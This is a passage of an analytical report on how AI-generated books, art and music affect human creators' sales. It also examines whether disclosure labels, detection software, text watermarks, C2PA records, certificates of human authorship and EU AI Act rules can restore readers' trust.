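In the lemons example, regular readers protected a known author. Holloway suggests in *What the Viral Study of AI in Self-Published Amazon Books* that such loyalty may be one reason AI-heavy books sell less, but he expects it to weaken as readers discover new "authors". Chakrabarty and colleagues had no data on loyalty, but they point out that an AI-assisted pen name could build its own following and then satisfy fans faster than any human author. One romance author, known as Coral Hart, reportedly released more than 200 novels under 21 names in a year and sold about 50,000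 copies. That is only about 250 copies per book, but The Decoder's *Human writers face an impossible race against chatbots that finish a book* reports that she earned six figures.

Authors who use AI may benefit from hiding it. The Decoder quotes Elizabeth Ann West, co-founder of a company that publishes only AI-generated novels: "If you hide that there's A.I., it sells just fine." Her own company discloses its use of AI. Reimers and Waldfogel note that Amazon requires authors to tell it about AI-generated text but does not tell customers. Amazon sales therefore show what readers buy when they aren't told about AI use, and books with AI-generated text might sell less if readers knew.

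Even established authors can lose sales. Jess Michaels has published 117 historical romances since 1999, ten of them *USA Today* best sellers. She is considering giving up publishing because her sales have dropped sharply and AI-powered imitators have multiplied quickly, according to The Week's *When bots write books*. Her experience alone cannot show how common this is or prove that AI caused the drop in her sales.

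Evidence from Pixiv, a website for art in the style of Japanese comics and animation, also counts against the idea that newcomers always lose most. In *Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?*, Kim, Jin and Lee (2026) studied what happened after the company behind NovelAI launched an image generator in October 2022. AI soon produced about 22% of the site's new illustrations but only 4% of its comics, because the generator could not keep characters consistent from one panel to the next. The researchers therefore compared illustrators with comic artists. They excluded existing members who took up AI (fewer than 0.5%).

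Illustrators' uploads fell by 10.1% relative to those of comic artists, and by 14.3% among those who linked to a site where they earned money. The fall was disproportionately large among the 1% who had posted most, though these artists were not necessarily the most famous and also had the most output to cut. Illustrations also received fewer bookmarks, especially if they depicted a series, such as Pokémon, that AI users had posted many pictures of. The illustrators most exposed to AI responded by drawing characters from a wider range of series.

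The stock-image site offers some evidence that weaker artists lose more. The estimated quality of images made without AI rose by 2% after AI arrived, which suggests that the artists who left had less appealing work. Some of them may have been beginners who would have improved. In Goldberg and Lam's earlier estimates, almost all new images in some small, specialised markets came to be AI-generated, so specialising does not necessarily protect artists.

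Sales of books by new and established authors are hard to compare because new authors' books contain AI text more often. In Reimers and Waldfogel's data, more than 40% of books by authors who started after 2022 contain AI text, compared with about 10% of books by earlier authors. The poor sales of new authors as a group are therefore weak evidence about newcomers who write every word themselves. None of these studies reports those newcomers' sales separately, although the lemons argument implies that they should suffer most.

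### What artists and authors earn

Sales per work don't fully measure income, since people can produce more, raise their prices or find other customers. *How Professional Visual Artists are Negotiating Generative AI in the Workplace* (Jiang, Taylor and Agnew, 2026) surveyed 378 professional visual artists, who reported overwhelmingly negative effects, including fewer job opportunities and more stress. Most of them strongly opposed using AI, which may have biased their answers, and people often can't tell why they lost a client.

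*The Labor Market Effect of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Artists* found little sign of falling earnings in American data up to 2023, though employment grew more slowly that year in some of the more exposed artistic occupations. The data end before most of the growth in AI-heavy books. They also cover whole occupations, so a salaried designer's earnings can mask an illustrator's losses.

Royalty records tracking the same authors since before 2022 would give a much better picture, particularly if they included people who have since stopped publishing. Amazon and the other large platforms hold such records. Researchers could use them to see whether established authors who publish more are earning more or only working harder to earn the same amount, and whether newcomers who use no AI still reach the point where writing pays.

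## Whether labels and proof of human authorship restore trust

Amazon doesn't tell customers which books contain AI-generated text, and none of the 14,419 novels in Chakrabarty and colleagues' sample included a statement about AI-generated text. In the lemons example, a novelist whose human-written book is unmarked is paid for an average work. A label on machine-made work or a certificate on human-made work could change that, but only if readers believe it and cheats can't easily get round it.

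| Remedy | Who vouches for the work's origin | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Self-declared AI label | The person who publishes the work | People who hide AI use usually get away with it |
| Label set by a detector | The platform's software | It misses some AI work and flags some human work |
| Watermark or signed record | The company whose tool made the work | Editing or a screenshot can remove it, and some tools add none |
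| Certificate of human authorship | The author, sometimes with outside checks | A false declaration may cost little |

### Labels added by users and platforms

Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, YouTube and LinkedIn require users to disclose realistic synthetic content that could mislead people, according to *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues, 2025). The rule relies on disclosure by people who may lose by it. In the lemons example, someone with a machine-made work earns 2 by labelling it and the value of an average work by leaving it unlabelled, so the label is used mainly by people who would have been truthful anyway. Russell and colleagues found disclosures in only seven of the 200 flagged newspaper articles they checked.

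Detection software can identify AI-generated content without the uploader's cooperation. The music service Deezer began tagging AI-generated music in June 2025 and has since tagged more than 14 million albums, as Wendel reports. In October 2026 it announced a setting that will let users remove fully AI-generated tracks from their search results, due before the end of the year. The company says its software recognises music from the most widely used generators, such as Suno and Udio.

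The accuracy of Deezer's tags depends on its detection software keeping up with new generators, and wrongly tagging human-made music as AI-generated hurts musicians. On peak days, just over half of the tracks Deezer receives are AI-generated, and up to 90,000 are not. If the software wrongly flagged one in a thousand of those, Deezer would drop up to 90 human-made tracks a day from its recommendations. New musicians would suffer most, since few listeners would search for them by name.

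Ipsos surveyed 9,000 people in eight countries for Deezer, and 80% agreed that services should clearly label both fully AI-generated and AI-assisted music (Wendel). Of the 6,672 who used streaming services, 72% wanted to know when a service recommended fully AI-generated music, and 41% wanted to filter it out. Deezer's filter will cover only fully AI-generated tracks, so it will not satisfy people who also want to know about AI assistance.

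Labels could also tell listeners something they don't know. Of the streaming users, 74% thought their playlists contained no fully AI-generated music, but 57% of newcomers to Deezer had some in theirs. However, Deezer sells its detection software, and people usually say yes when asked whether they want more information.

### Watermarks and signed records

A watermark in text is a pattern in the choice of words. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (August 2026) announced that future Claude models would add one. A model often reaches a point where several words would do, such as "grey" or "overcast" after "The weather today was cold and". A random number normally determines the choice. With a watermark, a secret key and the preceding few words determine it instead. Readers see no difference, but anyone with the key can later check whether the text follows the pattern.

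A simplified version shows what such a check can detect. Suppose a text has *n* places where either of two words would fit, and the key selects one word at each. A person who doesn't know the key will match its selections about half the time. If Claude chose the words at a share *m* of these places, the number of matches will exceed the number expected by chance by about

*z* = *m* × √*n*

standard deviations. If Claude wrote a whole text with 100 such places, *z* is 10, which is practically impossible by chance. If Claude only corrected the grammar and chose a tenth of those words, *z* is 1, which chance often produces. In a book with 10,000 such places, choosing a tenth of the words would again give a *z* of 10.

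A strong watermark result can come from a short text that Claude wrote or a long one that it partly edited. Knowing the text's length helps to estimate how many of the words Claude chose, but not who came up with the ideas. For example, Claude's translation of a person's essay carries a full watermark because Claude chose every word, even though all the ideas are the person's. Anthropic acknowledges that a watermark cannot distinguish text that Claude wrote from text it heavily edited.

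A missing watermark proves even less. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists several reasons why Claude's text might carry no detectable mark, including heavy paraphrasing and very short passages. The text may also come from another company's model, which uses a different watermarking key or none. Someone who runs a downloadable model on her own computer can leave the watermark out. An author who used no AI therefore cannot prove it by showing that her book has no watermark.

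Ordinary readers can't yet check Claude's text for a watermark either. Anthropic's detector is in private preview for some businesses and for organisations such as regulators, news media and independent researchers. Until access widens, watermarks are more likely to help an editor investigate a submission than to reassure someone choosing a book.

For images and other files, Anthropic attaches a record in the C2PA format, an open standard that camera makers and photo-editing software also use. The record can list the tool, the author and later edits, and its digital signature shows whether anybody has tampered with it. A screenshot of the file doesn't include the record, and some platforms remove it when people share a file.

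Removing a file's record of AI use hides that use, but it doesn't prove that a human made the work. If a camera digitally signs a photograph when it is taken, a forger can't simply add the same signature to an AI-generated picture, but could photograph a screen showing one. Signed records suit news photographers better than novelists, because software can record that a person typed a chapter, but that person may have copied it from a chatbot on another screen.

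### How costly a false certificate must be

The Authors Guild, an American writers' association, has offered a "Human Authored" mark since 2025. Authors may display it after declaring that a person wrote the book, apart from minor help such as spelling correction, and the scheme relies mainly on their honesty.

In the lemons example, readers value a human work at 10 and a machine-made one at 2, so falsely certifying a machine-made work raises its price by 8. Certificates separate the two kinds of work only if a fake one costs more than 8 and a real one costs an honest author less than 3, her surplus when readers pay 10.

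Most of the cost of faking comes from the risk of being caught. Let *c* be the chance that a check catches a false certificate, *f* the chance that it wrongly accuses an honest author, and *L* what either person loses when accused. If the certificate has no other costs, it works when

*c* × *L* > 8 and *f* × *L* < 3.

Both can be true only if *c* is more than 8/3 times *f*, so the check must catch fakes more than about 2.7 times as often as it accuses honest authors. A harsher penalty can't make up for a lower ratio, because honest authors face that penalty too.

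Detectors can deter careless cheats with little harm to honest authors. In the tests that *Is This Book AI-Generated?* cites, they caught 97% of ordinary AI-written prose. If they wrongly flagged 1% of human books, a penalty of 9 would deter cheating and reduce an honest author's payoff by only 0.09 on average. But the detectors caught just 3% of text from a model trained further on an author's own books. Deterring cheats who use such a model would take a penalty of at least 267, which would reduce an honest author's average payoff by about 2.7, nearly all of her surplus. If the false-alarm rate were 2%, she would do better not to apply.

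The penalty for a false declaration of authorship also differs between people. An established novelist caught lying could lose their career, while someone who publishes under many pen names can simply drop one. A signed declaration is therefore most believable from authors who already have a reputation, who need it least. Newcomers could submit dated drafts and notes, but a model can produce those as well. Writing under supervision would be harder to fake, but it is impractical for a novel that takes a year to write.

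Horton and colleagues found that people can judge human-labelled art more favourably when they compare it with AI-labelled art, so a certificate of human authorship might be worth having if readers trusted it. But the participants had no reason to think that anyone had faked the labels.

### How labels affect belief

People can misunderstand even an accurate label. Altay and Gilardi tested labels on true and false news headlines, some written by people and some by AI. Höltervennhoff and colleagues report that the labels lowered trust even in headlines that were true or human-written. Participants had assumed that AI wrote the whole text. A newspaper that labels an article because a reporter used AI to shorten it may therefore lose as much trust as one that let AI write the whole article.

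*Or they could just not use it?* (Toff and Simon, 2023) describes an experiment in which 1,483 Americans read one of three AI-generated news stories, with or without a label. The stories covered the film *Barbie*, a summit of world leaders and the criminal investigation of the US president's son. Participants trusted the labelled stories less, although they did not judge them less accurate or less fair. The drop was concentrated among publishers' best audience, people who already trusted news more and those who knew more about journalism. Listing the AI's sources largely removed the drop.

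More detail does not always help, though. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) describes a study of disclosures that explained a newsroom's AI use, human oversight and accountability. Readers said they preferred the detail and checked sources more often, but they reported less trust and subscribed less. Perhaps a list of sources helps readers judge the story, while a long account of AI use mostly reminds them that the newsroom used AI.

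Many of these studies recruited volunteers from online panels. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) instead used a probability sample of British adults, chosen at random and meant to represent the population. Half saw a text labelled as AI-generated, and the rest saw it without the label. The label lowered the text's perceived accuracy but had few wider effects.

Labels also seem to do little to protect people from persuasion. Hedrih (2026) reports an experiment in which more than 1,500 Americans read public policy messages labelled as written by AI or by a human expert. Most believed the labels. The messages still changed their views by almost 10 percentage points on average, regardless of the label, so people can apparently accept an argument even when they think less of its source.

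Höltervennhoff and colleagues tested whether labels on images help people recognise false claims. They showed 1,354 people in the European Union and the United States 24 social media posts, split equally among the four combinations of true or false claims and human-made or AI-generated images. One group saw no labels, another saw accurate labels, and the last group saw labels that were wrong on a third of the posts.

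People correctly rejected false claims paired with AI-generated images 84.9% of the time when the images were labelled and 82.1% of the time when they weren't. But the groups that saw labels were also more likely to reject true claims with AI-generated images and to believe false claims with human-made ones. Overall, they were slightly worse at telling true claims from false ones, averaging 0.41 on the *d′* index compared with 0.47 without labels, a barely statistically significant difference. People treated a label about the image's origin as a sign of whether the claim was true, even when a third of the labels were wrong.

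In a smaller experiment with 433 participants, labels lowered trust in accurate science posts and raised it in false ones, according to ScienceBlog's *AI Disclosure Labels Reduce Trust in True Science Posts*. The second finding conflicts with the image experiment, where labels made people reject more false claims that came with AI-generated images. Researchers would need to repeat the smaller experiment with more people and other topics before anyone relied on its results.

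Labels that state only a work's origin have had little effect on whether people intend to like, share or comment on it, according to *Unspectacular Feed*. Labels that warn of possible harm discouraged sharing more. Höltervennhoff and colleagues also describe a comparison of ten label designs. All ten convinced people that AI had generated or edited the content, but none changed engagement.

### Whether unlabelled work gains trust

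Labels would help human authors most if they made people trust unlabelled work more. *Implied Authenticity Effect?* (Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan, 2026) tested this in Germany with Instagram-style posts. Labels lowered the perceived authenticity of AI-generated images by about 0.27 SD. After seeing labelled images, people also judged unlabelled ones to be slightly more authentic, by roughly 0.05 SD.

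*The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* found the same pattern in two experiments in which 11,044 people judged political news posts. Labelling some of the content made the rest seem more authentic. People also believed the labelled posts less and were less willing to share them, even when the claims were true. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) notes that fact-checking warnings have a similar side effect, which persisted when researchers explained the labelling policy.

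Some extra confidence in unlabelled work is justified, because labels remove part of the AI-generated work from the unlabelled pile. If *q* is the base rate and *d* the share of AI-generated works that carry a label, the chance that an unlabelled work is AI-generated is

*q* × (1 − *d*) / (1 − *q* × *d*).

Suppose that 24% of works are AI-generated. If 90% of these are labelled, the chance that an unlabelled work is AI-generated falls to 3%. If a third are labelled, it falls to 17%. If only 3.5% are labelled, which was the disclosure rate among the flagged newspaper articles, the chance stays above 23%, and readers are mistaken to trust a work more because it has no label.

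Labelling only some AI content helps human authors a little, but it helps undisclosed AI work just as much because readers can't tell the two apart. The absence of an AI label also doesn't show that a claim is true, since an old photograph with a false caption wouldn't need one.

### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires companies that provide generative AI to mark its output in a form that software can detect. People and organisations that use AI to publish content must visibly label deepfakes and some texts. Both duties have applied since 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026). The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act, gave providers of systems already on the market before that date until 2 December 2026 to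 comply with the marking duty, but it did not delay the labelling duty.

The duty to label text is narrow. It covers AI-generated or AI-edited text that informs the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. The review must include checking the facts, so a spelling check or a quick approval doesn't count. According to the European Commission's examples, AI-generated fantasy novels and most advertising copy need no label, but a self-published, AI-generated book on climate change does if nobody competent has reviewed it.

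Most AI-heavy novels in the Amazon study would therefore need no visible label even if the law applied to them. A newspaper also doesn't need to label an AI-written article that its editor has properly checked. This exception fits the view that readers need someone to take responsibility for the text, but it won't help readers who want to know who wrote it.

The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, published in June 2026, describes one way to comply with the legal duties, which are binding even though signing the code is voluntary. By 18 November, 266 organisations had signed, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI (European Commission).

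The code requires watermarks in free-form text longer than 200 tokens (the words or parts of words that models process), according to the law firm Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026). Signatories must also make their watermark detectors work together by 2 February 2027, so that people won't have to check a suspicious text with each company's detector in turn. Google has already worked with OpenAI, Apple and others on its SynthID watermark, according to Massin's *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice* (2026), and Claude's text watermark is a version of the same method.

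### One label for many ways of working

Cable objects that a mark can show whether AI was involved, but not who the author is. She needed ten steps to explain how she had written one article with ChatGPT's help. The label "AI used" would apply equally to her article and to one that ChatGPT wrote from a single request, and readers who assume AI did all the writing would treat the two alike.

Labels can use more than one category to describe AI involvement. The first draft of the European code distinguished "fully AI-generated" from "AI-assisted" content. The final version dropped that classification but offers optional icons for fully AI-generated and AI-modified content, along with a basic icon that can link to further details. Even with two categories, a text that is three-quarters machine-written fits neither well.

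A middle category may not help authors much if it is vague, since Raj and colleagues found the same penalty for a person using AI as for AI alone. But people do distinguish between tasks. In Deezer's survey, 45% found it acceptable for their favourite artist to use AI to produce, mix or master tracks, while 54% found it unacceptable for the artist to use it to create a full track with little human involvement. The reason given for using AI also matters. In research described in *Unspectacular Feed*, people responded better to AI-generated news images when the publisher said it was protecting somebody's privacy than when it said it was saving money.

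A short description of how AI was used, such as "translated by AI and checked by the author", would answer more of Cable's objection than adding another label category would. It would still depend on the author's honesty, since no watermark can confirm it. Meta has warned that a growing range of labels could end up "overwhelming people", PPC Land reports. Meta has an interest in avoiding the work of building and displaying those labels, but the concern is reasonable because readers already overlook simple ones. Detailed descriptions make the most sense for things people choose slowly, such as books, and the least sense in a feed they scroll through.

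### Trials in real shops and feeds

Nearly all of this evidence comes from people rating works that researchers showed them. A platform could randomly assign users to see labels on none, a third or nearly all of the AI-generated works in their feeds, then record what they open, share and buy. If labels help human authors, unlabelled human work should gain readers as more AI-generated work is labelled. Chen and colleagues suggest testing whether reliable disclosure has the largest effect on works that people liked and believed to be human-made.

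Deezer could run a simpler trial by offering its filter to a random half of its users first. It could compare the share who switch it on with the 41% who said they wanted one, and check whether users offered the filter play more music by little-known human artists than the other half.

To test whether certificates of human authorship affect sales, an online bookshop could show the mark to a random half of the visitors to each certified book's page. If 2% of visitors normally buy, reliably detecting a rise to 2.2% would take about 81,000 visits in each group. The shop should include many first novels, because a certificate that raises sales only for famous authors would not help new ones.

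Researchers would also need to test how easily people can fake the certificate. They could submit books of known origin, including some written by models trained on a particular author's style, and count how many fakes pass and how many human authors the checks wrongly accuse. If the checks caught 30% of the fakes and accused 1% of the human authors, the certificate could work in the lemons example with a penalty of 27. If the checks caught only 2% of the fakes and accused the same 1% of human authors, any penalty large enough to deter the cheats would also drive away the newcomers.
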